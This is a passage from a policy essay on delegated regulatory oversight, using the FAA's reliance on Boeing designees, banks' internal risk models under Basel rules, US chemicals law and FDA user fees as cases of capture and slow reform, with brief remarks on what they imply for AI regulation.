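Some people in the FAA knew about the redesign because the agency's test pilots had taken part in the flight tests. They did not tell the office that oversaw Boeing or the office that set pilot training, and both found out only after the first crash. The review team thought that engineers with full information would probably have demanded a separate study, and that the study would have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' controls. Hiring more engineers would not have been enough if the agency still failed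 to pass on what they learned.

Designees at Boeing had also seen the danger. In December 2015 one asked whether a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS, and in 2016 another asked about repeated activation. Colleagues explained the concerns away, and neither reached the FAA. The delegation model described earlier assumes that a company uses everything its employees know, but in this case their knowledge did not change the decision.

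### Years of warnings about delegation

The FAA had received warnings about the delegation system long before the MAX flew. In 2011 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA had not trained its engineers properly to oversee designees and that some offices failed to deal with poor performers. In 2015 he found that the agency had no reliable way to work out how many staff it needed for this oversight. Its inspectors often caught paperwork errors rather than dangers. In February 2017, a month before the MAX's certification, three unions representing FAA staff warned that a planned reorganisation would cut engineers' involvement in oversight by 60 per cent. They called it naive to expect a company under financial pressure always to judge its own work correctly.

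Policy instead moved toward more delegation. In 2012, Congress told the FAA to work with industry on problems in certification, and the agency set up a committee co-chaired by an FAA manager and a Boeing employee who advised on the company's designee programme. The FAA expanded delegation on the committee's advice. The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 extended it again, weeks before the first crash. The act also directed the FAA to open an office to make delegation more consistent, and to convene a panel of manufacturers, safety experts and FAA unions to review it.

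Officials had been told for seven years that oversight was too thin, so ignorance can't explain this record. But the FAA had 24 engineers for all of Boeing's aircraft, and an agency that can't do the work itself has a strong reason to keep delegating it, even when it knows that delegation is working badly.

### When the FAA's own engineers objected

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the crashes partly on regulatory capture. MCAS is not a clear example of capture, because most of the officials involved did not understand what they were approving. In two other disputes, the FAA's engineers understood the risk, but their managers sided with Boeing.

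According to Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, a colleague proposed enclosing the 787 Dreamliner's lithium batteries in a steel container in case they caught fire. Managers did not support the proposal and left the decision to Boeing's designees, who concluded that the batteries complied without a container. In January 2013, batteries on two Dreamliners produced fire and smoke. The FAA grounded the aircraft and then required a steel container.

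The other concerned the MAX's rudder cable, which fragments from an exploding engine could cut. In 1989 a similar engine failure disabled the controls of a DC-10, and 112 people died. In 1997 the FAA told Boeing that it would expect better protection in future designs. When managers proposed in 2016 to let the MAX comply without a design change, at least six specialists refused to agree. A review panel then found the proposal below the minimum safety standard, and an oversight board backed the panel. In all, 18 FAA officials opposed it, 13 of them technical experts. The responsible manager replied that the agency had followed its rules and procedures, and the design did not change.

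The rudder cable played no part in the crashes, and managers are entitled to overrule their experts, but the decision is hard to attribute to a lack of knowledge. In a survey of the FAA's safety staff in 2019 and 2020, 56 per cent of respondents in the certification service said that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions, which suggests that many would have recognised the pattern. However, only a quarter of the safety staff replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to reply.

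### What changed after the crashes

The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, after China, the EU and Canada had already done so. The grounding lasted 20 months. Boeing's importance to the economy did not prevent the grounding once the danger was public.

Boeing's influence continued while the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. Senate Commerce Committee staff, working for a Republican chairman, concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Boeing had not disclosed its own 2012 result on the same question.

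At the end of 2020, Congress passed a bipartisan certification reform act that followed from the House investigation, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on DOT Inspector General’s Second Report* (2021). Practice changed more slowly than the law. In February 2021, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General reported that Boeing's designees were still not independent enough and that FAA engineers were still struggling to fit oversight around their certification work. The agency was also short of engineers, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). The FAA had made some changes by then, but the auditors concluded that "much work remains", according to Gates's *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*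 (2021).

The FAA accepted all 14 of the audit's recommendations, and by June 2026 the Department of Transportation OIG listed only two as open. That record is a better test of the new law than the audit itself, which came two months after the law, too early to show whether it would work.

Both unfinished recommendations bear directly on the MAX. One is for the FAA to update its rule on changes to existing models so that it properly addresses new technology in old designs. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. More than five years after accepting that the rule needed revision, the FAA had not finished revising it. Any manufacturer that updates old designs would have to adapt to a new rule, so ordinary switching costs may account for some of the delay. The other unfinished recommendation is for formal records of approvals by the office that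 let Boeing remove MCAS from the manual.

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. The cause was poor manufacturing, a problem at Boeing that the FAA had known about for years. In a settlement that took effect in 2016, Boeing paid $12 million and promised better quality control after cases that included misshapen fasteners and tools left inside aircraft. It faced up to $24 million more if it broke the terms. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that Boeing had missed some of its obligations and that the FAA had not imposed the extra penalty. Even the full $36 million would have been tiny compared with Boeing's gross profit from 2010 to 2015, which was more than $80 billion.

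After the crashes, the FAA withdrew Boeing's authority to issue the airworthiness certificate that each finished MAX needs before an airline can fly it. The agency returned part of that authority in 2025. Boeing's designees continued to approve design work throughout.

### The case for keeping delegation

Defenders of delegation point to the safety record. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while operating more than ten million flights a year. Regulators around the world also delegate, for the same reasons as the FAA.

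The record is impressive, but it is weaker evidence about the present system than it seems. It excludes both MAX crashes because the airlines were foreign. Many of the aircraft flying in those years also dated from before 2009, when FAA-appointed engineers reported to the agency more directly. The FAA later grounded both the 787 and the MAX, which Boeing developed under the newer system.

The cost of ending delegation is a stronger argument for keeping it. Boeing's chief engineer on the 787 said that certifying the plane took the FAA 200,000 hours, roughly a hundred people working for a year, even with designees doing much of the checking. To replace 1,500 designees, the FAA would have to hire many experienced engineers, and the obvious place to find them is Boeing. More cheaply, the FAA could let designees speak freely to its engineers and require them to report serious doubts. Either change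 might have brought the MCAS concerns to the agency before the first crash.

### Knowledge or economic weight?

The FAA's need for Boeing's engineers probably did more than Boeing's economic weight to delay reform of the system that delegates certification work to the company. Boeing's importance to the economy did not stop the FAA from grounding its best-selling aircraft or from taking back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates. The FAA had the staff for that job, because inspectors can check a finished aircraft against an approved design without being able to judge the design itself. It left design approval with Boeing's engineers because they understood the designs.

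Economic weight better explains why officials did not act on problems they already understood. The FAA's experts had identified the battery and rudder-cable risks, and the agency knew about the manufacturing faults but did not impose the extra penalty. The evidence for this explanation is less direct, because nobody has shown why the managers decided as they did, and some may have disagreed with their engineers. If commercial pressure was the reason, hiring more engineers would do little to help, since thirteen technical experts had already objected to the rudder cable without changing the manager's mind.

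## Bank capital rules based on the banks' own risk models

Boeing's designees check aircraft against rules the FAA wrote. Large banks have more freedom because they supply the numbers that determine how strict their main safety rule is.

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have at stake, rather than money it has borrowed from depositors and others. Suppose a bank has lent out €100, of which €8 is capital and €92 came from depositors. If borrowers fail to repay €5, the shareholders bear the loss and the depositors are safe. If borrowers fail to repay €12, the bank is €4 short, and a government that insures deposits has to make up the difference. The prospect of a rescue encourages banks to take more risk, with less capital, than is good for everyone else, so governments set a minimum level of capital.

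### From fixed weights to the banks' own estimates

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of central banks and supervisors, agrees standards that its members adopt at home. Its first accord, in 1988, sorted assets into a few groups, each with a fixed "risk weight". Loans to companies had a weight of 100 per cent, and a bank needed capital equal to 8 per cent of the weighted amount. A €100 loan therefore needed €8 of capital whether the company was thriving or close to bankruptcy. This gave banks a reason to prefer lending to weaker companies, which would pay more interest.

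Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks keep fixed risk weights or use their own models. In the simpler version of the model-based approach, a bank estimates the probability that a company will default within a year, and a formula in the rules converts this into a risk weight. For example, a probability of 0.38 per cent gives a weight of 65 per cent, so the bank must hold €5.19 of capital against an unsecured €100 loan. If the true probability is 0.54 per cent, the bank should have held €6.09. In the advanced version, the bank also estimates how much it would lose if the company defaulted.

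Supervisors had good reasons to accept banks' own risk models. Using them made risky lending more expensive than safe lending and rewarded banks for learning to measure risk properly. The rules also set capital requirements slightly lower on average for banks that used models, to offset the cost of building them.

German supervisors approved a model only after the bank had used it internally for at least three years, and the bank had to check the model's estimates every year. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters between them, and the supervisors could not examine them all at once.

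### Two estimates for the same company

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses the comparison created by the slow approvals to test whether banks reported risk honestly. The data come from the German central bank's register of large loans and cover 2008 to 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample chose to use models, but these were the largest and accounted for about half of the loans.

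Suppose a company borrows from two of the 45 banks. One has approval to use its model for this kind of loan, while the other is waiting for approval and uses the fixed weight. Both must report the probability that the company will default within a year, but only the first bank's estimate affects its capital requirement. The two estimates should be about the same, since they concern the same company in the same year, but the estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 per cent lower. The gap remained when the researchers allowed for differences between banks, so it was not simply that some banks were more optimistic than others.

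The lower estimates were also wrong. Between 2.1 and 3.0 per cent of the loans under approved models defaulted each year, while the banks had predicted 1.8 per cent on average. For loans whose models were still awaiting approval, the same banks' predictions matched the default rate in 2008 and were slightly too high afterwards. The banks could evidently predict defaults fairly well when their predictions did not affect their capital requirements.

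The errors were largest for the loans that banks reported as safest. The formula is steepest there, so a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital. Behn and colleagues divided the loans under approved models into four equal groups and recalculated the requirement from actual defaults:

| Probability of default that the bank reported | Capital required per €100 of unsecured loan | Capital required at the actual default rate |
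|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Across all four groups, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, 76 per cent more than the rules required for these loans. The researchers call this a back-of-the-envelope figure.

### Did the banks know?

Several findings suggest that the banks were doing this to save capital. Banks with less capital to spare reported lower probabilities of default for the same company than banks with plenty. Banks also charged higher interest on loans under approved models, an average of 8.8 per cent compared with 7.9 per cent on other loans, although they reported those loans as safer. The interest rates are weaker evidence because the researchers had to infer them from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part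 of the sample.

When a model won approval, the banks did not lower their estimates of default risk for existing loans, probably because supervisors would have noticed. The problem was mostly in new loans. By 2010, loans from the first year of Basel II had defaulted more often than predicted, and the error was about one percentage point larger than for loans from the year before. One possible explanation is that the models rely partly on judgement, for example about the quality of a company's managers, and loan officers had less reason to record their doubts.

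The order of approvals was not random, which could have distorted the comparison, but banks submitted their best-tested models first, so the approved models should have been more accurate than the others. Behn and colleagues also consider an innocent explanation. If several banks assess a company and the most optimistic one wins its business, the risk estimates on new loans will be too low even if every bank is honest. This may account for some of the gap, but an optimistic bank would normally charge less interest, and these banks charged more.

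The study cannot establish whether banks had captured the supervisors. The largest banks benefited from the rule, increasing their lending by about 9 per cent relative to banks that could not afford the models and kept fixed weights. That is consistent with regulatory capture, but also with supervisors missing the problem. Supervisors assessed models one at a time, which left them with fewer defaults to learn from, and they could not see what interest the banks charged.

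Behn and colleagues cite three other papers that confirm their findings in different settings. The evidence is more mixed where euro-area central banks also rate companies. Across companies that both had rated, commercial banks' ratings were on average more cautious than the central banks'. But they were significantly less cautious for loans that the banks had used as collateral to borrow from the central banks, particularly large loans. A shortage of cash at the banks partly explained the difference, but a shortage of capital did not. Banks therefore do not seem to understate risk everywhere, and saving capital is not their only reason when they do.

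Some of the error may also be unintentional. Oversimplified models and wrong assumptions can cause banks to underestimate risk, according to *Severity over quantity*, Beyer and Kund's study of the extra capital that supervisors demand when a model has flaws.

The delegation model described earlier assumes that a company's knowledge stays the same whatever the agency does with it. In Germany, banks' risk estimates became less accurate once supervisors used them to set capital requirements. The same could happen under AI laws that rely on companies' own safety frameworks. Behn and colleagues doubt that models written by supervisors would have solved the problem, because banks would have changed their lending to suit those models too.

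### A floor under the models

Central bankers were publicly discussing the problem by 2014, when Jens Weidmann, then head of Germany's Bundesbank, said that the flaws of the risk-based approach needed fixing and that the Basel Committee wanted to reduce banks' leeway. When the reform came, the Committee's *Basel III* (2017) explained that many people had lost faith in banks' reported capital ratios at the peak of the financial crisis.

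The committee's governing body agreed the reform on 7 December 2017. The reform's main limit on models is the output floor. As KPMG's *Basel Committee revised standards on the output floor* (2017) sets out, a bank calculates its total risk-weighted assets twice, once with its approved models and once with the standard weights. It must use the higher of the first total and 72.5 per cent of the second.

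Suppose a bank has €100 of risk-weighted assets under the standard weights and €50 under its own models. At 8 per cent, it would need €4 of capital under its models. The floor raises its risk-weighted assets to €72.50 and its required capital to €5.80, which is 45 per cent more but still less than the €8 required under the standard weights. If its models had given €80, the floor would have made no difference.

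The floor reduces the incentive to understate risk. The bank in the example could raise its estimates from €50 to €70 without needing more capital, so it gains nothing by keeping them low. But the floor doesn't correct the estimates, and it applies only to the bank's total. A bank could report far too little risk on its safest loans and stay above the floor because its other loans have high weights.

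The output floor also treats honest and dishonest banks alike. If the bank's loans really are as safe as its models suggest, the floor makes it hold more capital than the risk warrants. The bank could then replace some safe borrowers with riskier ones who pay more interest, and its requirement would not change until its models' total passed €72.50. The 1988 accord had the same fault, which the models were meant to correct.

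### Why the models stayed

The committee added a floor and left the models in place, an example of layering. By 2017, banks had spent a decade building their lending around the models. In Germany, a bank that chose the model-based approach had to move nearly all its loans to it, typically within five years, and could not move them back. The bank needed permanent staff to test and recalibrate the models, and supervisors needed staff to check them. Banks had also planned their capital assuming the lower requirements would continue. Walker (2025), in *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor*, reports that the full floor would raise EU banks' risk-weighted assets by about 8 per cent on average. At the basic 8 per cent capital requirement, an extra €500 billion of risk-weighted assets would require €40 billion more capital.

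The committee had another reason to keep the models, however. Abolishing them would have made the rule simpler but much less sensitive to risk. Bundesbank (2018) lists the aims of the reform as reducing the unexplained variation between banks and the risk of faulty models, while balancing sensitivity to risk against simplicity.

This is also the banks' main defence. A fixed weight treats every company without a credit rating as equally risky, which is plainly false, and a bank that has lent to a company for years knows more about it than a table of weights can show. In the German data, the approved models predicted which companies would default better than the unapproved ones did, even though their estimates were too low overall. A model can therefore rank borrowers well and still leave a bank with too little capital. The banks have a good case for using models to compare borrowers, but a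 much weaker one for letting the same models set the total amount of capital.

### Delays in the United States and the EU

Under the 2017 agreement, the new standards were to start in January 2022 and phase in over five years, according to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, 2017), which hosts the committee. As of December 2026, the EU is still phasing in the floor, and the United States plans not to adopt it.

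American regulators supported the agreement when it was announced but did not make a full proposal to apply it until July 2023. The proposal went further than the international standard and would have raised capital requirements significantly. It failed because Congress, the banking industry and governors of the Federal Reserve opposed it, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms To Capital Requirements* (2026).

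In March 2026 the regulators proposed a new plan, which has no output floor but replaces the internal models that large banks use for credit risk with standard risk weights. Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* (2026) puts the resulting cut in required capital at up to 4.8 per cent for the largest banks. The Fed's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the year, as Schroeder (2026) reported in *Bowman*. Better Markets has filed a lawsuit accusing her of secretly meeting the heads of Wall Street banks to manipulate the rules. The Fed has asked the court to dismiss the suit as premature because the rules are not final, according to Perera (2026), in *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*.

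US regulators are about to drop the models that American banks built, which weakens the view that models are too deeply embedded to remove. The models are probably easier to drop in the US because they save banks less capital there than in Europe. Under the existing US rules, the largest banks calculate their requirement with both their own models and the standard method, and must meet the stricter result, so a model can never take them below the standard figure. Removing it spares them a calculation. In Europe, models do reduce the requirement, so banks there have far more to lose. The capital that models save therefore seems to explain their survival in Europe better than the cost of replacing them does.

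European banks objected to the floor from the start, and the American decision has strengthened their argument that they cannot compete under stricter rules than their rivals. On 17 July 2026 the European Commission promised "clear proposals" to reform the floor. Mondaq's *Commission Communication On The Competitiveness Of The Banking Sector* (2026) lists delays and deviations in other countries among the Commission's concerns and gives the first quarter of 2027 as the expected date for draft laws.

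The EU's financial services commissioner, Maria Luis Albuquerque, gave a further reason in an interview reported in The Business Times' *Europe seeking ‘balance’ in review of capital rule ditched by US*. Many European companies have no credit rating and depend on bank loans, so the standard weights fit them badly. She has a point, at least about Germany, where only 0.1 per cent of the companies that Behn and colleagues studied had an outside rating. She played down the idea of abolishing the floor and hinted at temporary changes instead, but temporary changes can last. The EU already gives banks transitional relief from the floor, and making that relief permanent would cut requirements by 2033 more than any other option that Walker's *Rewriting the output floor* (2026) compares.

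A lack of knowledge may explain why supervisors took years to respond to the understated estimates, but it can't explain the delays since 2017. The European Central Bank's supervisors, who examine the models, support the floor. The Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank, has warned that if the EU weakened the floor, it would lose its standing to demand that other countries keep to the agreement. Supporters of delay base their case on lending and competitiveness, as one would expect if economic dependence were the cause.

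The concern about lending has some basis. When Basel II cut German banks' capital requirements on some loans by about one percentage point of the loan amount, the banks increased those loans by about 8 per cent more than their other loans. A higher requirement could well reduce lending in the same way. But many of the extra loans went to the companies whose risk the banks had understated most, so some of the lending Europe would lose would have been more expensive under an accurate model.

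## US chemicals law: forty years without a major revision

Bank supervisors receive more risk estimates than they can check, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates industrial chemicals in the United States, had little safety data on most of the chemicals in use. The main cause was the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which Congress did not substantially revise until 2016.

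### Evidence before testing

The 1976 act largely banned PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, but let companies keep selling the other chemicals already on the market. The EPA had to show that a chemical warranted testing before it could order a company to test it. If the agency suspected that a solvent damaged workers' livers, an animal study might settle the question. But the EPA needed some evidence of danger before it could demand the study, and the company had little reason to look for it.

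Bergeson & Campbell (2005), a law firm that works for chemical companies, notes that the EPA could get around this by justifying tests with information on production and exposure. But companies held much of that information too, and the EPA had to write a regulation to require the tests. In an early review, GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, cited EPA estimates that one such rule would take about five years. Nine or more years could pass before the agency regulated a harmful chemical. A committee created by the act had recommended 38 chemicals or groups of chemicals for testing, and the EPA had not yet required tests on any of them.

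Even with test results, the EPA could restrict a chemical only if the agency showed that the chemical posed an "unreasonable risk", and then it had to choose the least burdensome remedy that would work. The remedies ranged from a warning label to a total ban.

About 62,000 chemicals were on the market when the EPA began its reviews in 1979. By 2006 it had required tests on fewer than 200 of them, according to GAO's *Chemical Regulation*. Bergeson & Campbell report that it had restricted only five substances or groups of substances under its main power over existing chemicals. The agency couldn't know which of the 62,000 were harmless. Many may be, so these figures don't show how many dangerous chemicals it missed.

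The EPA got more data through a voluntary programme, in which companies supplied test results on about 2,800 chemicals that they made or imported in large quantities. That was over ten times as many chemicals as the EPA had ordered tests on. This supports the view that regulators can learn by cooperating with companies. However, for more than 200 other high-volume chemicals, the industry had not agreed to provide data, and the EPA would have had to go back to the slow process of ordering tests.

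### The asbestos ban

Asbestos shows what the act demanded of the EPA even when the agency had evidence of harm. The EPA knew that asbestos causes cancer, and in July 1989 it banned most asbestos products. Companies sued, and in 1991 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in New Orleans, struck down most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The judges held that the EPA had not shown a ban to be the least burdensome approach, as Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA To Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge* (2025) explains. To ban an asbestos brake lining, for example, the agency would have had to show that labels or limits on workers' exposure would not do enough, which is much harder than showing that asbestos kills people.

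The ban still covered flooring felt, rollboard, some kinds of paper and any new use of asbestos, according to EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase Out*. Most other uses remained legal.

Rothschild (2024) writes that after 1991 the EPA never again tried to ban a chemical under the old law. The court had overturned only one rule, and a better-prepared ban might have survived, but officials who expected to lose had little reason to spend years preparing one. This is Pierson's "expectations" mechanism, in which people's belief that a situation will continue helps it continue.

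The EPA was slow to act even before the ruling. In 1984, seven years earlier, GAO's *EPA’s Efforts To Identify And Control Harmful Chemicals In Use* reported that the agency had acted to control only four existing chemicals. It had identified another 22 that needed testing but had not finished any of the rules requiring those tests. The burden of proof was already slowing the agency before the court increased it.

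### Why Congress waited forty years

Bad drafting can explain why the EPA did so little, but not why Congress kept the law. Congress's own auditors criticised the act in 1984, 2005, 2006 and 2009. Yet as of August 2007, Congress had never amended the part of the act that covers these powers, according to *The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* by Schierow (2007).

Party division only partly explains the delay. Democrats controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress in 1993–94 and 2009–10 but did not reform the law. The reform passed in 2016 under a Democratic president and a Republican Congress. However, Senate rules make it hard for one party to pass a contested bill alone, so reform probably needed support from both parties.

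The chemical industry's change of position fits the timing better. Senator Frank Lautenberg, a New Jersey Democrat, had introduced several bills to require manufacturers to show that their chemicals were safe, but none became law. In 2013 he agreed on a compromise with David Vitter, a Louisiana Republican, and the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, supported it. Lautenberg died soon afterwards, and Congress named the 2016 act after him.

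Manufacturers had come to want a federal law partly because California, Maine, Washington and other states had passed their own laws on toxic chemicals in consumer products. A company that sold the same plastic bottle nationwide might have to change it for one state and label it in another. Large retailers also began to tell suppliers which chemicals to avoid. A weak federal regulator could not reassure these retailers, because customers had little reason to trust its approval. Manufacturers therefore came to prefer a single federal rule, and Anthropic has said it would prefer one for AI.

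Other pressures also favored reform. The European Union began requiring safety data from manufacturers in 2007, so many American companies already had to produce some of it. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* also counts the 1991 asbestos ruling among the reasons for the reform, but the ruling was 25 years old by then, and the auditors' criticisms were older still. Unlike the ruling and the audits, state laws and lost customers made the old law costly for the industry itself.

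This is good circumstantial evidence that industry influence kept the law in place, but it doesn't establish whether the EPA was captured. Schierow notes that the 1976 act told the EPA not to create unnecessary economic barriers to innovation. Congress had thus given the EPA a reason to be less strict, similar to the agency's reason in the earlier example for knowingly setting a rule too low. By Carpenter's measure, which compares an agency's conduct with what the legislature intended, the EPA was partly following Congress's instructions.

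### The 2016 bargain

The Lautenberg Act gave the EPA stronger powers and gave manufacturers some protection from state law:

| | 1976 act | After 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The EPA had to justify tests and write a rule to require them | The EPA can also issue an order, including when it needs data to evaluate a chemical |
| New chemicals | The EPA chose which ones to examine closely | The EPA must decide on the risk of every one |
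| Existing chemicals | The EPA had no duty to work through them | The EPA must evaluate them and restrict those that pose an unreasonable risk |
| Cost | The EPA had to choose the least burdensome remedy | The EPA ignores cost when judging risk, but considers it when choosing a remedy |
| State law | The EPA made few rules that could displace state ones | Many EPA decisions block new state restrictions |

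The last row describes preemption, the displacement of state or local law by national law. Once the EPA has restricted a chemical, or found that it poses no unreasonable risk, states generally can't add new restrictions for the uses and risks the agency considered. They also usually can't add restrictions on a high-priority chemical while the agency is evaluating it. Older state restrictions remain in force.

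Most of this protection from state laws depends on the EPA reaching a decision, so manufacturers who want it have some reason to want the agency to finish its work. A law that blocked the states immediately would not have given them that reason.

The new testing power only partly solved the original problem. The EPA no longer has to prove that a chemical is dangerous before ordering tests, but it still has to prove that it needs them. According to JD Supra's *Court Vacates TSCA Section 4 Test Order*, a court threw out a test order that the EPA had issued in March 2022 because the agency had not supported it with substantial evidence.

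### What happened to the new restrictions

In the decade after the reform, the EPA restricted at least six substances, compared with five substances or groups in the three decades before 2005. The six are asbestos, the flame retardant decaBDE, and four chemicals used mainly as solvents or to make other chemicals: methylene chloride, perchloroethylene, trichloroethylene and carbon tetrachloride. However, few of these restrictions are secure.

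The asbestos rule has done best. In March 2024 the EPA banned several uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still used in the US, with deadlines spread over several years. In June 2025, under President Trump, the agency told the Fifth Circuit that parts of the ban might go too far and that it planned to spend about 30 months rewriting them. It dropped the plan in July after an outcry from asbestos opponents, according to the Star Tribune's *Trump administration pulls back on plans to rewrite Biden-era asbestos ban* (2025).

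On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges to the rule, 35 years after it struck down the first ban. Trade associations had argued that the rule was too strict, and unions and health groups that it was too weak. The judges found that none of them had shown enough evidence of harm to themselves or their members to have a right to sue. The ban therefore stands, although the court did not decide whether the rule was lawful (National Law Review, *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing*).

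Two months earlier, the same court had struck down the whole 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers. In 2020, during Trump's first term, the EPA examined 53 uses of the solvent separately and found an unreasonable risk in 47. Under President Biden, it instead made one finding for the chemical as a whole and stopped assuming that workers wore adequate protective equipment. It then phased out all but 13 uses.

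The judges rejected both changes, according to National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval*. They held that the EPA must assess each use, and must take protective equipment into account when substantial evidence shows that workers wear it. They also criticised the agency for basing each exposure limit on a single study. They said it had not shown that its bans were necessary or properly considered feasible alternatives.

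This comes close to the "least burdensome" test that Congress removed in 2016. The agency again has to explain, with evidence, why something milder than a ban would not be enough. The court had some basis for this in the new act, which limits restrictions to what is necessary to remove an unreasonable risk. But if other courts agree, the agency will still face a heavy burden of proof despite the 2016 change.

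Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025) reports that the EPA itself had abandoned two of its legal positions a few weeks before the hearing, so a hostile court is not a full explanation. Another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, sent back the decaBDE rule for the opposite reason, finding that the EPA lacked the evidence to leave some kinds of exposure unregulated. The agency is reconsidering the rules on the other three chemicals.

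The difference between asbestos and methylene chloride may also reflect how many companies still needed each one. American industry had mostly stopped using asbestos before the 2024 ban, while methylene chloride still had dozens of uses. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they fit the idea that a strict rule lasts longer when little of the economy depends on what it bans.

### Fees and the attempt to loosen the law

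The 2016 act also lets the EPA charge chemical companies fees to cover about a quarter of certain costs. The agency expected to raise $20 million a year but collected between $2.7 million and $5.5 million in all except one year from 2019 to 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fees to Administer Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026). Even $5.5 million is less than 7 per cent of the EPA's 2018 estimate of the work's annual cost. An agency is unlikely to go easy on an industry to protect so little income.

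The fees mattered more as an opportunity to reopen the law. They were due to expire at the end of September 2026, and the Environmental Law Institute's *TSCA Legislative Action in 2026* (2026) observes that renewing them gave lawmakers a chance to make wider changes. In January, House Republicans released a draft that would speed up approval of new chemicals and narrow the concerns the EPA could raise about them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Draft House Bill Floats Major Changes to Key US Chemicals Law* (2026). For existing chemicals, the draft would tell the EPA to focus on exposures that are "more likely than not" to cause unreasonable risk, and not to assume that companies break other safety laws, according to a summary on Hill Heat (2026).

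The industry has a reasonable complaint about new chemicals. The EPA has 90 days to review each one and often takes longer. At a Senate hearing in March, a chemist speaking for an industry coalition said that the agency restricts the vast majority of new chemicals, including biodegradable ones that pose little risk. Companies often develop new chemicals to replace more toxic ones, so a slow review can leave the more toxic product on the market. Michal Freedhoff, who ran the EPA's chemicals office under Biden, agreed that parts of the Senate's draft bill would help but warned that other parts could prevent the agency from getting data it needs, according to National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review*.

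Neither draft became law, although Republicans held both houses and the presidency. In September, Congress extended the fees only until 11 December and postponed the other changes, as National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports. Democrats then won both houses in the November elections. The obstacles that helped preserve a weak law for forty years now helped preserve a stronger one, which suggests that they slow change in either direction.

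The law can still weaken without a vote if the EPA lacks the staff to carry it out. National Law Review's *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (2026) reports that the agency's workforce has shrunk by about 20 per cent since the Biden administration. By mid-2026 the EPA was falling further behind its legal deadlines, according to National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). It still had to propose restrictions on fourteen chemicals, and a court had ordered it to finish ten risk evaluations by the end of the year.

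## Drug review paid for by drug companies

The EPA's fees are too small to explain how it treats chemical companies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medicine can go on sale in the United States, relies much more on fees from the companies it regulates. In 2008 those fees were due to cover about half of the $680 million cost of reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Drug review is therefore a good place to check whether economic dependence makes a regulator lenient.

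### What the fees pay for

Before the fees, people usually complained that the FDA was too slow. In 1992 it took an average of more than 29 months on each application, and other countries were the first to approve 70 per cent of new medicines. These figures come from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), a letter from the business lobby supporting the fees.

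That year Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) describes it as a bargain. Drug companies pay a fee when they apply to sell a new drug, and a yearly fee for drugs they already sell. The FDA uses the money to review drugs faster, mainly by hiring staff. In return, it promises to decide on 90 per cent of applications by a deadline. The deadline for an ordinary drug was 12 months at first, and fell to 10 months after Congress's 1997 renewal of the law. The deadline for a drug that offers a major advance over existing treatments was 6 months.

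The companies pay for a decision by a certain date, and the decision can be a refusal. "It does not buy yes," the consultant Steven Grossman said in BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind*. No law requires the FDA to meet the deadlines, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. But the agency risked losing tens of millions of dollars that paid for staff if it missed them.

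As an ordinary drug's 12-month review deadline approaches, the FDA has a strong reason to finish in time. After the deadline, the drug counts as late whether the FDA approves it a week or several months later, so the pressure drops. If the deadlines affect reviewers, approvals should bunch just before them and fall off afterwards.

### Approvals just before the deadline

Carpenter and colleagues looked for this pattern in 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated how likely the agency was to approve a drug that was still waiting. The results for ordinary drugs, relative to a common baseline of 1, were:

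| Month of review | Submitted before 1993 (no deadline) | Submitted 1993–97 (12-month deadline) | Submitted after 1997 (10-month deadline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 11.7 | 3.8 |
| 14 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

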